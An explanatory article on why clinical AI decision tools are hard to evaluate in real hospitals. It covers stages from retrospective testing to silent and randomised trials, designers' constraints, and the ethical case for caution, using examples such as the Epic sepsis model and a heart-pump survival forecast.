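# Why clinical AI tools are slow and difficult to evaluate in real hospitals

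## Clinical decision tools and how they are tested

A clinical decision tool is software that gives clinicians a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommendation about a particular patient. An online drug handbook does not count, because its contents are the same for every patient. Most clinical decision tools work through the electronic health record, the hospital's software for patient records, which supplies the patient's details and displays the result.

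Older tools mostly apply rules that experts wrote down, such as a reminder to check a patient's kidneys before prescribing a certain drug. Newer ones use models that a computer has derived from earlier patients' data. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds. Clinicians can inspect a rule and see why it was triggered, but written rules miss much of what experienced clinicians know but cannot easily put into words. A model derived from data can pick up subtler patterns, but it can also pick up errors and biases in the data, and it is often hard to see how it works.

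One widely used example is a risk score for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health records, released the second version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2022. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using this version in August 2025.

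Unlike the Epic score, AI Consult is built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, uses it to check the notes that its clinical officers type during a visit. Clinical officers see patients alone, much as nurse practitioners do. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which an officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed it. The Epic score is a single number, whereas a language model produces free text, which can differ between two identical queries. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that this makes it harder for researchers to specify in advance what they are testing.

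### Accuracy, decisions and patients

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026) separates four things people can mean when they ask whether such a tool "works". Discrimination is the ability to score patients who have the condition higher than those who do not. Calibration means that predicted risks match observed rates, so about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent should fall ill. Clinical utility depends on the benefits and harms that result when staff act at a given threshold. Showing that a tool leads to better patient outcomes requires evidence that using it improves care.

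The sepsis score can discriminate well and still flag mostly patients without sepsis, because the condition is uncommon. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and measured discrimination between 0.82 and 0.92. This means that if one picks at random a patient who developed sepsis and a patient who did not, the first has the higher score roughly 82 to 92 times in 100. In 1,000 visits at the University of Michigan, about 41 of the patients in the analysis would have sepsis. A threshold low enough to catch 60 per cent of them flags 25, along with about 163 of the other 959 patients, so only some 13 in every 100 flagged patients have sepsis.

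An alert's accuracy does not show whether it changes what staff do. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, argues that emergency departments should judge sepsis alerts not only by accuracy but also by changes in care, such as faster antibiotics without more overtreatment. Staff may ignore the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

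A tool can improve clinical decisions without measurably improving patients' health. Researchers tested AI Consult in a randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved the quality of clinical decisions, but made no significant difference to patients' short-term outcomes. The trial does not rule out a benefit, because treatment failed in only about 2% of patients, which left little room to show an improvement.

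### The usual order of tests

In a hypothetical example, a small company has built a tool that predicts which patients on a general ward will suddenly lose kidney function within two days and suggests which of their drugs to stop. A hospital is interested in the tool.

The team first runs the model on past records of patients whose outcomes are already known and counts how often its predictions were right. It starts with the hospital that supplied the data and then, if the team is careful, tests the model on data from other hospitals and later years. This shows whether the records contain enough information to predict kidney failure at all. However, doctors who worry about a patient's kidneys order extra blood tests, and a model may use those extra tests as its signal, in which case it will warn only the doctors who were already worried. Something similar happened with the Epic model. *When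 the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the model's reported performance as 87 per cent overall, but 53 per cent when researchers used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture.

The next step is a simulation or a vignette study, in which clinicians make decisions about written cases instead of live patients. The team might give twenty doctors the same ten cases, five of them with the kidney prediction attached, and ask what they would prescribe. This tests whether doctors understand the display and whether the advice changes their choices, though researchers disagree about how well choices on paper predict choices on a ward.

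The third test is a silent trial, in which the team connects the tool to current patients' data but hides its output from the clinicians treating them. A model that did well on historical data may do worse here because, for example, a laboratory result arrives four hours late. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* lists what this phase can check: whether the data are available, whether predictions come in time, whether predicted risks match actual outcomes, and how many alerts staff would have received. Reviewers found huge variation in the methods and measures used in silent trials and a lack of clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

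The fourth step, live evaluation, is the first in which clinicians see the kidney predictions while caring for real patients. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) define live evaluation as one where the decisions have a direct impact on patient care. The team keeps it small, perhaps one ward for a month, with a senior doctor checking every change of prescription. The team wants to know whether the tool is safe, when and why clinicians override it, and how their use changes as they gain experience. Vasey and colleagues compare this stage to the first two phases of drug testing, which come before any large trial.

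Some teams supervise the tool so closely that it cannot affect care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), health workers wrote care plans with and without a language model, and then on-site physicians re-examined every patient and provided the treatment themselves.

The next step is a randomised trial, which tests whether the tool helps patients do better. The trial assigns the tool at random, so the two groups should differ in little else. For the kidney tool, the team would probably choose a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, such as all of one clinician's patients, to care with or without the tool. A doctor who has learned from the alerts to stop a certain drug early will keep doing so even without an alert, which would blur a comparison between patients of the same doctor. The Kenyan researchers likewise randomised clinical officers.

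If the hospital adopts the tool, monitoring begins and continues for as long as the tool is in use. Fosset and colleagues distinguish technical monitoring from impact monitoring. Technical monitoring tracks the model itself, for instance whether its predictions become less accurate as patients and treatments change. Impact monitoring tracks what happens to patients, such as deaths and length of stay. Both are needed because a model may stay accurate while clinicians gradually stop acting on it. Impact monitoring has no comparison group, so a fall in kidney failure on the ward might be unrelated to the tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in practice.

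This order is an ideal. Vasey and colleagues noted in 2022 that the field had no agreed names for the stages, and published versions differ. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also lists six stages, but it makes testing on other hospitals' records a separate stage and leaves out written cases. Hospitals also skip steps. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without first checking them on their own patients. Their test of the second Epic model across several health systems was the first by outsiders, and it appeared about four years after the model's release. The randomised trial is the step most often missing. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues searched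 for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025, and found that researchers had evaluated three of them for clinical effectiveness. The count covers all kinds of AI devices, so it is only a rough guide to decision tools.

### Formative and summative evaluation

Formative evaluation means testing an unfinished design in order to improve it, while summative evaluation means testing a finished tool to find out whether it works. Suppose a nurse remarks that the kidney alert always appears during the drug round, when she has no time to read it. In a formative study, the team is looking for such remarks and moves the alert the next day. Making the same change halfway through a randomised trial would cause a problem, because the trial would then have tested two different versions of the tool, each for only half its length.

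Vasey and colleagues, who wrote their guideline with 151 experts, report mixed opinions on changing a tool during an evaluation. Some researchers think this should not be allowed in a comparative trial. But early studies seldom aim for a final verdict, and for these the guideline favours cycles of testing and revision, provided that the team works safely and reports what it changed. AI Consult went through such a cycle. Penda introduced the first version in February 2024, and clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda then revised the tool and tested it again.

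A team can still revise a tool after testing it on past records, on written cases or in silent mode, where it runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. A randomised trial is nearly always used to judge a finished tool. Small supervised use can help a team improve the design or judge the finished version. It is also the first stage where an unfinished design could harm a patient.

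### Who is involved, and what each can refuse

The clinicians who would use the kidney tool can decline to look at it, follow its advice, or take part in a study of it. *Unremarkable AI* (2019) describes how Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman took a tool for heart-pump decisions to three American hospitals, where the busy clinicians agreed to look at one design but had no time for a revised one. Senior physicians in those hospitals made the decisions, while nurse practitioners and coordinators used the computers, so persuading the computer users to try the tool did not guarantee that it would reach the physicians.

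Designers are researchers in human-computer interaction who study and shape how people use a tool. They are usually not clinicians, and they have the least power to refuse. They can withhold a design they think isn't ready, but they need permission to enter a ward. Developers, the people or companies that build the tool and its model, can refuse to disclose how the model works or to change it for one hospital.

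An independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. Wong and colleagues needed approval at every participating site, even though they only analysed scores and outcomes and the risk was low enough that they did not need patients' consent. Quality improvement, which is work hospitals do to improve their own service, often gets a lighter review than research.

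Hospital IT staff control the connection to the electronic health record. If they refuse to connect a tool, or have no time to, someone has to enter the data by hand. At one hospital that Yang and colleagues visited, a nurse practitioner had typed in each patient's data to get a prediction for the weekly meeting. The team gave this up after a year, when two journal articles reported that the models were badly calibrated. Managers can also bar outsiders through hospital policy, and patients can refuse to take part in studies that require their consent.

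### Four constraints and three views of them

Researchers who study decision tools in working hospitals report that these powers of refusal add up to four constraints. Yang and colleagues list them in a single sentence, drawing on earlier work that includes Coyle and Doherty (2009), in *Clinical Evaluations and Collaborative Design*, a paper about technology for mental health care. In plain words:

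1. A team may not test an unfinished design in the clinic.
2. An evaluation takes months or even years.
3. A team cannot revise its design and then test it again.
4. Healthcare professionals must run the evaluation, and designers may not.

Many designers think the constraints ruin design, because teams discover their mistakes only when they can no longer fix them. Many clinicians and ethicists think the constraints protect patients from tools not yet shown to be safe. A third view, based on hospitals that already test and revise tools during routine care, is that hospitals cause much of the delay themselves and could test faster if they chose.

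## Why designers say tools must be tried early

Designers base their case on past failures. Researchers had been building clinical decision tools for some 30 years when Yang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that almost all these tools had failed outside the laboratory, including ones that had done well in it. Clinicians rarely used them, so patients could not benefit. Healthcare researchers who reviewed the failures mostly blamed too little attention to how clinicians work rather than poor predictions.

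In a typical laboratory study, a clinician leaves the ward, sits down at a prototype and uses it for one decision that the researchers have picked. On the ward, the same clinician would first have to notice that she needed help, then find a computer and open the tool. Many tools fail at these steps, which the laboratory study skips. In earlier fieldwork at three heart-pump programmes, Yang, Steinfeld, Zimmerman and others found that clinicians considered most of their patients textbook cases and saw no need for a computer's help. They made their decisions on ward rounds, in hallways and in meetings, and seldom in front of a screen. A laboratory study would have missed this because the researchers provide the computer and choose the decision.

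Language models have not removed the problem. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025) describes tools that turn a clinician's rough notes into a formal record. The developers had expected structured notes, but clinicians often wrote a few informal words or nothing. Some began writing a second, tidier set of notes for the software, which added a step to their work, and the software could not handle the variety in those notes either. These tools are not decision tools, because they give no advice about a patient, but they show the kind of misfit designers have in mind. The trouble comes from the combination of the model and the clinician's habits, and nobody sees it until clinicians use the tool in their daily work.

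AI Consult, the Kenyan tool that checks clinical officers' notes, had a simpler problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that the first version gave clinicians feedback only when they asked for it. Penda Health saw some improvement in care when they did ask, but a clinician who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to ask, and Penda wanted a safety net for every visit. It rebuilt the tool to run in the background and check the notes at set points, such as after the clinician records vital signs and the main complaint. The two versions might have scored the same in a test on written cases, because a researcher would have made sure the clinicians saw the advice.

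Designers add that problems found late take more work to fix. *User experience design methodologies for developing a tele-round platform* describes software for remote ward rounds in public intensive care units in Brazil. The clinicians were too busy for regular design workshops, so the team relied on interviews and quick reactions to prototypes, and kept correcting the platform after its launch. The team thinks that involving clinicians more closely might have revealed the obstacles sooner and prevented some of those corrections.

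This diagnosis has less evidence behind it than its confident tone suggests. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) agrees that clinicians ignore tools that take too long or interrupt their work, but adds that the evidence is sporadic because developers rarely test AI prospectively in real clinics. Designers are therefore generalising from the failures that happened to be reported.

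One remedy is to study the work before building anything. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, followed a two-person team in Wales that decides which emergencies need a mobile intensive care crew. Each day, the ambulance control centre receives nearly 2,000 calls and the team sends crews to about 15 incidents. A researcher attended the service's meetings and training days and sat with the team over several shifts. Wilson and colleagues identified three decision steps and concluded that an algorithm would be most useful at the first. They cite as a caution an earlier algorithm for emergency dispatch that performed impressively by its own measures but failed to improve dispatchers' decisions.

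Observation can stop a team from building the wrong tool, but designers also want a trial because observation cannot show how people will behave with a tool that does not exist yet.

### A detective game for adolescents in therapy

Coyle and Doherty, computer scientists at Trinity College Dublin, describe the four constraints most fully. They built Personal Investigator, a 3D computer game for adolescents in psychotherapy. The game is not a clinical decision tool, but it had to go through the same kind of review.

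Designers say that evaluation in mental health care takes from several months to several years. Before it starts, an independent panel of professionals must be satisfied that the study is safe and likely to do some good. Any substantial change to the system then requires another ethics review, so they describe repeated evaluation as "generally not possible". Only completed systems can be evaluated, and mental health professionals carry out the evaluation because few designers have the training to sit in on a session with a troubled child. Requiring a new review protects patients from untested changes, but it also gives a team a reason to leave a known fault unfixed.

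In the game, the player joins a detective academy to investigate one of their own personal problems. Characters introduce the steps of solution-focused therapy, in which patients set a goal and look for strengths that will help them reach it. The player writes answers in a notebook. The therapist sits alongside, and they discuss what comes up.

The team improved the game a lot before any patient saw it. It interviewed about 20 therapists, sketched game worlds on paper and built prototypes. In the first prototype, characters asked open questions aloud and players typed their answers. Players would expect a reply, which the software of the time could not produce, so the team introduced the notebook. Independent therapists then reviewed the game and spotted details that its makers had missed. The game was set in a school, where many adolescents in therapy have had a bad time. One character was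 a policeman, which might upset players who had been in trouble with the law. Another spoke in a formal English accent and said "splendid", which might put off teenagers from poor city neighbourhoods.

Three therapists then piloted the game with four adolescents, after which the team rebuilt it from scratch on a commercial game engine. In the main evaluation, eight therapists used the new version with 22 adolescents at several sites over six months. The adolescents were aged 10 to 16, and their difficulties ranged from low self-esteem to suicidal thoughts.

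The designers could not enter the sessions or watch recordings of them. They could give the adolescents a questionnaire only through the therapists, most of whom chose not to hand it out. The designers relied instead on questionnaires completed by the therapists and on interviews afterwards. The therapists rated the game helpful or very helpful for 19 of the 22 adolescents and were neutral about the other three. These ratings are encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the therapists who gave them had run the sessions.

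Live use also exposed two faults that nobody had raised in the interviews or the expert review. Many adolescents in mental health services have trouble with reading and writing, and several struggled with the typing the game required. All the therapists also wanted to pause, rewind and replay the game, because something in it would start a serious conversation and they needed to stop the game while they talked.

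Coyle and Doherty offer two explanations for why so many therapists failed to mention that their patients found reading hard. The therapists may have thought it too obvious to point out. Or they may not have foreseen that a game would make literacy matter, since therapy consists of talking and their work had never depended on literacy. Experts can describe their current work, but some of what they know becomes relevant only when a new tool changes that work. This is the best argument designers have for early trials, and it applies to hospital wards as much as to therapists' offices.

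Designers might have found both faults without a live trial. They could have learned about the reading problem from a book. *Design and Evaluation Guidelines for Mental Health Technologies* (Doherty, Coyle and Matthews, 2010) notes that the British Medical Association had described literacy difficulties as common among young people with mental health problems. The association's guide appeared in 2006, a year after the team published its pilot, which was too late to help with the first version of the game. The playback problem was harder to predict because it arose from what two people did together in front of the screen. Therapists acting out a session with the game might still have run into it, and the Dublin group used this kind of role-play in later projects.

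The expert reviewers had warned about the policeman, but he was still in the game during the six-month study. One therapist reported that he appealed to clients more than any other character. Another described a girl, referred by a court, who visibly drew back from the computer when he appeared. The team could not tell from the early warning what to do about him, because he suited some patients and alienated others. Coyle and Doherty concluded that therapists should be able to adapt such a game to each patient.

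### A heart-pump forecast on a meeting slide

Yang and colleagues designed a tool that forecasts how long a patient with severe heart failure would live after surgeons implanted a mechanical pump. The pump is the only chance of a longer life for many patients who cannot have a transplant, but many die soon after the operation.

Physicians would not go looking for a forecast, so the designers proposed showing it at the weekly meeting where each of the three hospitals discussed candidates for a pump. Their software would pull each patient's details from the electronic health record, prepare the slides for the meeting and place a small survival chart in the top right-hand corner. Physicians could pass over the chart if it matched their own view, but everyone in the room would see any conflict. The designers hoped a nurse could then point to the chart instead of contradicting a surgeon on her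 own authority.

To find out whether any of this would happen, the designers needed a real meeting about a real patient. None of the three hospitals would allow it, because all of them felt that the chart might influence a life-or-death decision. Hospital B's policy also barred outsiders from observing its meeting, so the designers could only hold interviews there. Hospitals A and C let a local physician present the slides at a meeting while the designers watched, though the designers did not interview all the physicians at Hospital A afterwards. At all three hospitals, clinicians were willing to spend time on only one design.

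The designers interviewed 17 heart-pump clinicians for at least an hour each. Nine were senior cardiologists or surgeons, and eight were mid-level staff such as nurse practitioners. They also spoke to six physicians from other fields, including orthopaedic surgery and obstetrics, to learn whether the idea might work for other group decisions.

Privacy rules kept real patients' data off the slides, so clinicians on the team invented two patients from pieces of former cases. Whenever a physician presented one of them, a long, awkward silence followed. Physicians explained that they judged patients partly by looking at them and talking to them, and social workers had not met the family. With no actual patient to discuss, people asked where the model came from and whether it had been through clinical trials. When they heard that it had not, they suggested that the designers were wasting their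 time.

Clinicians also drew opposite conclusions from identical forecasts. Some took the survival estimate to mean that a pump would be futile, while others thought it meant the surgeons should operate at once, before the patient got worse. Others thought the chart was meaningless because every candidate's would look the same. The disagreement might be due to a flaw in the chart. It might equally be due to the patient being hypothetical, or be the ordinary disagreement that the meeting is there to settle. The study could not separate these explanations.

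Trying the tool early was still useful. The chart showed, for example, that a patient would live for 21 days if the surgeons implanted the pump "now". But surgeons hardly ever operated on the day of the meeting, and clinicians asked whether the 21 days would start today and whether they could wait. They also wanted to know which of a patient's risks they could treat. They could not learn this from the model, because a factor that predicts death does not necessarily cause it. A team that finds such problems early can correct a confusing label, or warn users about the difference between prediction and cause, before the tool affects anyone's care. Nobody objected to having a forecast in the meeting, and mid-level staff were enthusiastic about software that would prepare their slides. The designers had also wanted to learn whether physicians would ignore the chart when the forecast matched their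 own judgment and slow down when it did not, but that question remained open.

Hospital C had already run something close to that experiment on its own. A nurse practitioner there typed in patients' data for a year, until the team learned that the model was badly calibrated. The hospital's cardiologists had chosen the model carefully. According to Yang and colleagues, five randomised trials had validated it nationally.

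This story gives designers some support. The hospital's record system held four other models for predicting the results of an implant, and clinicians never used them because each required someone to enter all of the patient's data by hand. But the staff did the same work for the fifth model for a year, and gave up when they stopped believing in it. One of them explained the decision by complaining about both the typing and the worthlessness of the number. Poor fit made the tool laborious to use, and once staff doubted its accuracy, they saw little reason to do the work. The usual diagnosis, that fit matters and technical performance is secondary, does not describe what happened at Hospital C.

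The hospital had also shown forecasts about its own current patients every week, so it evidently didn't object to having forecasts in the meeting. It then refused to let the designers do the same, most likely because their model had no published trials, whereas the hospital had chosen the earlier model itself on the basis of such trials.

### The circular problem

Yang and colleagues came away believing that they were caught in a circle. Spelled out, their reasoning runs as follows:

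1. To find out whether a design works, designers need clinicians to respond to it as they would in a real decision.
2. Clinicians respond that way only when they have a real patient and a working model they trust. Otherwise they fall silent or interrogate the model.
3. They trust a model only once researchers have validated it, and this must include validation on new patients, preferably at their own hospital.
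4. To validate a tool on new patients, researchers need a design that has already proved effective.
5. To prove the design effective, they need clinicians to respond to it, which returns them to step 1.

If every step in this argument is right, no new tool for a high-stakes decision can ever get started. Some do, so at least one step must be too strong.

Step 4 is the weak step because it treats two kinds of validation as one. In a silent trial, researchers can check whether a model's forecasts come true without showing them to clinicians, so nobody has to prove that a display works. A silent trial could also provide the local evidence that the heart-pump physicians asked for. Only the other kind, which tests whether patients do better when clinicians have the tool, needs a design for clinicians to use.

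A design need not have proved effective before a trial. Researchers run trials because they do not know whether something works, so a committee that insisted on proof in advance could never approve one. According to Coyle and Doherty, the committee must be confident that a study is safe and likely to have a positive impact. This is hard to show for a new design, but a team can do it with evidence from earlier, safer tests.

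So there is a way out of this circle, but for heart pumps it is slow. The smallest of the three hospitals implanted about 40 pumps a year. To check forecasts of one-year survival there, a team would have to collect patients for a year, then wait another year for the last outcomes, all for about 40 results. If the model had given ten of those patients a 70 per cent chance, five, seven or nine survivors would all be unsurprising, so the team would learn little about whether 70 per cent was right. Pooling several hospitals would provide more results, but it would not help to check forecasts for patients whom the physicians turned down, since nobody can observe how long they would have lived with a pump. Even a good result in silent mode might not have satisfied some physicians at these hospitals, who wanted randomised trials.

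### Testing in stages

A year after the paper on the detective game, Doherty and colleagues recommended testing in stages. Experts first review an early version. People who resemble the patients but are not in treatment then try it, in a test that is quick to arrange and allows for failure. A small clinical pilot follows, and then a large trial, the only stage for which the team has to freeze its design. Before the large trial, Doherty and colleagues expect each stage to reveal faults that require the team to redesign the tool and sometimes return to an earlier kind of test.

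One of the designers' own projects was a mood diary for mobile phones, which patients filled in between therapy sessions. Some patients worried that friends would find it, and some declined to use it for that reason, so the team added a PIN, shortened the name on the screen from "MoodDiary" to "MD" and removed the emoticon-style icon. These changes were small, and perhaps not "substantial" enough to require a new ethics review, but they mattered to the patients, and the designers could hardly have guessed at them from a laboratory.

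Hospital teams have worked in a similar way. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* describes an aid that helps resuscitation teams share information. Its designers tested it in simulated emergencies, redesigned it and tested it again, then introduced it in an emergency department and evaluated it there after a year. The hospital's review board exempted the project from full review because it was part of routine education. The example shows that a team can revise a design many times before it reaches patients. It is less relevant to the circular problem, because the aid makes no predictions and clinicians therefore had no model to distrust.

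Clinicians' limited time also constrains early testing. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies in an online experiment instead of an in-person simulation, partly because simulation participants have to be at the hospital for the session. Even online, recruiting experts was difficult. The paper presents such experiments as a first filter before more resource-intensive simulations.

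Testing the heart-pump tool in stages would have solved some problems and left others. Interviews and rehearsals could have caught the confusion over "now", and a silent trial could have begun to answer the doubts about the model. But these would probably not have shown whether a nurse would point to the chart when a senior surgeon had already made up his mind. Mid-level staff told the designers that they hesitated to contradict physicians, and that some of them had gradually withdrawn from the decisions. Whether a chart would embolden them depends on the surgeon, the patient and the stakes, and at least two of these are missing from a rehearsal.

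Staged testing therefore breaks the circle only if somebody permits a small live trial while the design can still change. The detective game had such a trial, with four adolescents, but the heart-pump designers never got one. This supports a narrower claim than designers often make. Most faults can be found without a live trial, but some of the important ones can't, and a large trial is too late to discover them.

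### Where the four constraints come from

The list of four constraints has given the designers' argument much of its persuasive force, though the argument does not depend on it. Yang and colleagues present the list as a summary of what researchers have reported and cite three sources, but only one clearly supports it.

All four constraints appear within a few paragraphs of the paper by Coyle and Doherty, in wording that the 2019 list follows closely. Both mention incomplete designs or systems, months stretching into years and repeated evaluation, and both end by saying that healthcare professionals conduct the evaluation "rather than" specialists in human-computer interaction. The 2019 list leaves out several qualifications. Coyle and Doherty were describing mental health care, and they wrote that repeated evaluation was "generally" impossible because it required a new ethics review.

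A more serious loss was access to patients, who were the main users of Coyle and Doherty's game for adolescents. But the users of a clinical decision tool are clinicians, and Coyle and Doherty wrote that the same restraints do not apply to contact with professionals. The Dublin team also managed to evaluate its game twice, with a complete rebuild in between, despite the added burden that a change of that size, by its own account of the rules, called for a second ethics review.

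Another of the three sources suggests the opposite. *Design In The "Medical" Wild* (Kulp and Sarcevic, 2018) reports that working in a live setting allowed "many design iterations" of a digital checklist for medical emergencies. In the same project, medical experts on the research team first used the checklist in actual resuscitations (Kulp and Sarcevic, 2017, *Design In The Wild*), and trauma leaders later used it in 187 more (Sarcevic, Marsic and colleagues, 2024, *Analysis of Factors Associated with Clinical Checklist Compliance*). The two main difficulties Kulp and Sarcevic name in their 2018 abstract are working through research coordinators and fitting training around busy schedules. The first somewhat resembles the constraint on who may run a study, but neither resembles the other three constraints.

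The remaining source, *HCI research in healthcare* (Sellen, Furniss and colleagues, 2014), is a four-page invitation to a workshop on which theories might help designers who work in health care. It mentions barriers to introducing new technology, the influence of regulation and hospital culture, and a difference between designers' methods and those of clinical research, but it does not state any of the four constraints. Yang and colleagues write that researchers "have shared" the constraints, so they may have had in mind conversations like those at an earlier workshop in 2013, where researchers exchanged experiences of fieldwork in hospitals. Readers cannot check such conversations.

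The three citations thus provide only one general statement, from one research group, about an unusually sensitive branch of medicine, and the same group described a more flexible process a year later. The constraints may still be true, but anyone who cites the 2019 list as the shared finding of several studies overstates the evidence for it.

The heart-pump study is better evidence than the list because in it the designers report what happened to them in hospitals. It supports the claim that designers are limited in how they can revise and retest, though for a different reason from the one given in Dublin. No committee blocked a retest, but the clinicians were busy and would not look at the chart again. The designers had revised the chart earlier, with a cardiologist and a nurse practitioner on their team, and they adjusted it to each hospital's routine after the first interviews there.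 But they could not change it in response to a meeting and then return with the new version.

The study adds no evidence about how long evaluations take, since the designers do not report that theirs took months or years. It mostly contradicts the list's claim about who must run them. The designers conducted the interviews themselves and sat in on the meetings at two of the three hospitals, although a physician presented the slides.

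Hospitals A and C applied a narrower version of the ban on unfinished designs. They allowed a mock-up, with no working model behind it, into a meeting where physicians decide who gets a heart pump, but not for patients whose cases were then open. Some of the physicians wanted a stricter limit because they thought it unethical even to discuss the output of a model that no trial had validated. One compared doing so to "looking at a crystal ball".

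## Why clinicians and ethicists resist unproven tools

Doctors expect a drug to be shown to work before they use it on a patient, and the physician who spoke of a crystal ball was applying the same rule to software. Many clinicians and ethicists think the rule should cover any decision tool. A tool that can change what a doctor does can also change what happens to the patient, which makes it an intervention, like a drug or an operation. *AI as an intervention* (2025) builds on this idea, arguing that because a tool is meant to improve patients' outcomes, developers should choose its task, model and tests with those outcomes in mind.

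On this view, a hospital owes its patients some evidence that a tool will help them, and a review by people who did not build it, before the tool influences their care. Sometimes it also owes them the chance to refuse. *Clinical research underlies ethical integration of healthcare artificial intelligence* (McCradden, Stephenson and Anderson, 2020) argues that familiar concepts from research ethics can guide AI tools into practice. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) divides the route into three stages: work with existing data, a silent period and a prospective study. So people who hold this view accept live tests, but expect a team to pass safer ones first.

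### The reasons for caution

The oldest reason is that a patient's welfare comes before knowledge. Doctors' organisations from around the world agreed on this principle in the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethics for medical research. Under the current version, from 2024, the search for knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests. The World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* also lists scientific rigour among the ethical principles. Rigour is an ethical matter because a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge.

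Watching a surgeon react to an AI survival forecast may teach designers something that helps future patients, but the patient being discussed that day bears the risk. The study must be acceptable for that patient too, however much the designers would learn. This requirement limits research but does not ban it, and doctors routinely run risky trials under the Declaration of Helsinki.

Clinicians are also responsible for the decisions they make with a tool. American physicians have a legal duty to treat patients with the skill and diligence their profession expects, and a patient who is harmed can sue for malpractice. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 physicians to imagine using an AI tool to choose a drug and its dose at a large hospital. The physicians saw ways to use it for the good of patients and colleagues, but said that unclear liability would lead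 them to avoid its recommendations. Courts judge malpractice partly by professional guidelines and expert testimony. An untested tool has neither to support it, so a doctor who followed its advice and was wrong would have little evidence to defend the decision.

Nineteen people's responses to an imagined scenario can show what physicians fear, but not how a court would rule. Fear of lawsuits also leads doctors to protect themselves, which does not always protect patients. Mansi and colleagues cite research in which physicians' worries about lawsuits often raised costs for patients without clearly improving the quality of care.

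Another worry is that a number on a screen influences doctors even when it is labelled "experimental". They cannot forget a forecast of 21 days once they have seen it, and the label does not tell them how much weight to give it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, consulted 14 experts about a tool that screens diabetic patients' eyes for damage without a specialist. Several said that the risks were hard to weigh in advance, because nobody yet knew how the tool would change people's work. One mentioned both automation bias and its opposite, automation neglect, and wanted the study protocol to specify how the treating team should use the output.

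Labeling a tool as unvalidated may help, since the heart-pump physicians dismissed a forecast once they heard that no trial had validated the model. But a tired doctor treating a real patient might not dismiss a red warning on the screen.

Finally, a trial result describes only the version of the tool that was tested. Suppose a team shows its kidney alert to doctors for six months, finds fewer cases of kidney failure, and then changes the threshold and the display. The result describes the old version, so the patients took a risk for an answer that was soon out of date. Tools that keep learning from new patients are an extreme case. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research*, ask whether treating patients with such a system is itself research. If it is, the research continues for as long as the system is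 in use, and every patient treated with it is a research subject.

This argument has less force against formative studies, which look for faults to fix, because their findings still apply after the tool changes. For example, a nurse who has no time to read alerts during the drug round won't have time to read them in the next version either. The argument does explain why a committee would hesitate to approve a large or risky study of an unfinished tool.

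### The comparison with drug testing

In *Transforming sepsis management*, Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI tools should meet the same standard of proof as drugs. Drug companies must show in randomised trials that their products benefit patients, whereas hospitals adopt most AI models after tests on past records and occasionally on another hospital's data. For high-stakes decisions in critical care, Papareddy and colleagues want standards similar to those for medical devices and diagnostic tests, including prospective trials that measure patient outcomes.

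Trial results so far support clinicians and ethicists who resist unproven tools. *To warrant clinical adoption AI models require a multi-faceted implementation evaluation* (van de Sande, Chung and colleagues, 2024) examined 64 randomised trials of AI decision support, excluding medical imaging. In 31 of them, the tool did not significantly improve the main outcome, though some of these trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit. All 64 tools had looked good enough for someone to fund a trial, so early promise was not a reliable sign that a trial would show a benefit.

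Unlike a pill, which contains the same chemical in every hospital, a decision tool has an effect that depends on where it is used and who reads it. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that the effect also depends on whether the score is easy to access and whether an effective treatment exists. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, call the tool and the practices around it an "intervention ensemble" and argue that hospitals should evaluate the whole ensemble.

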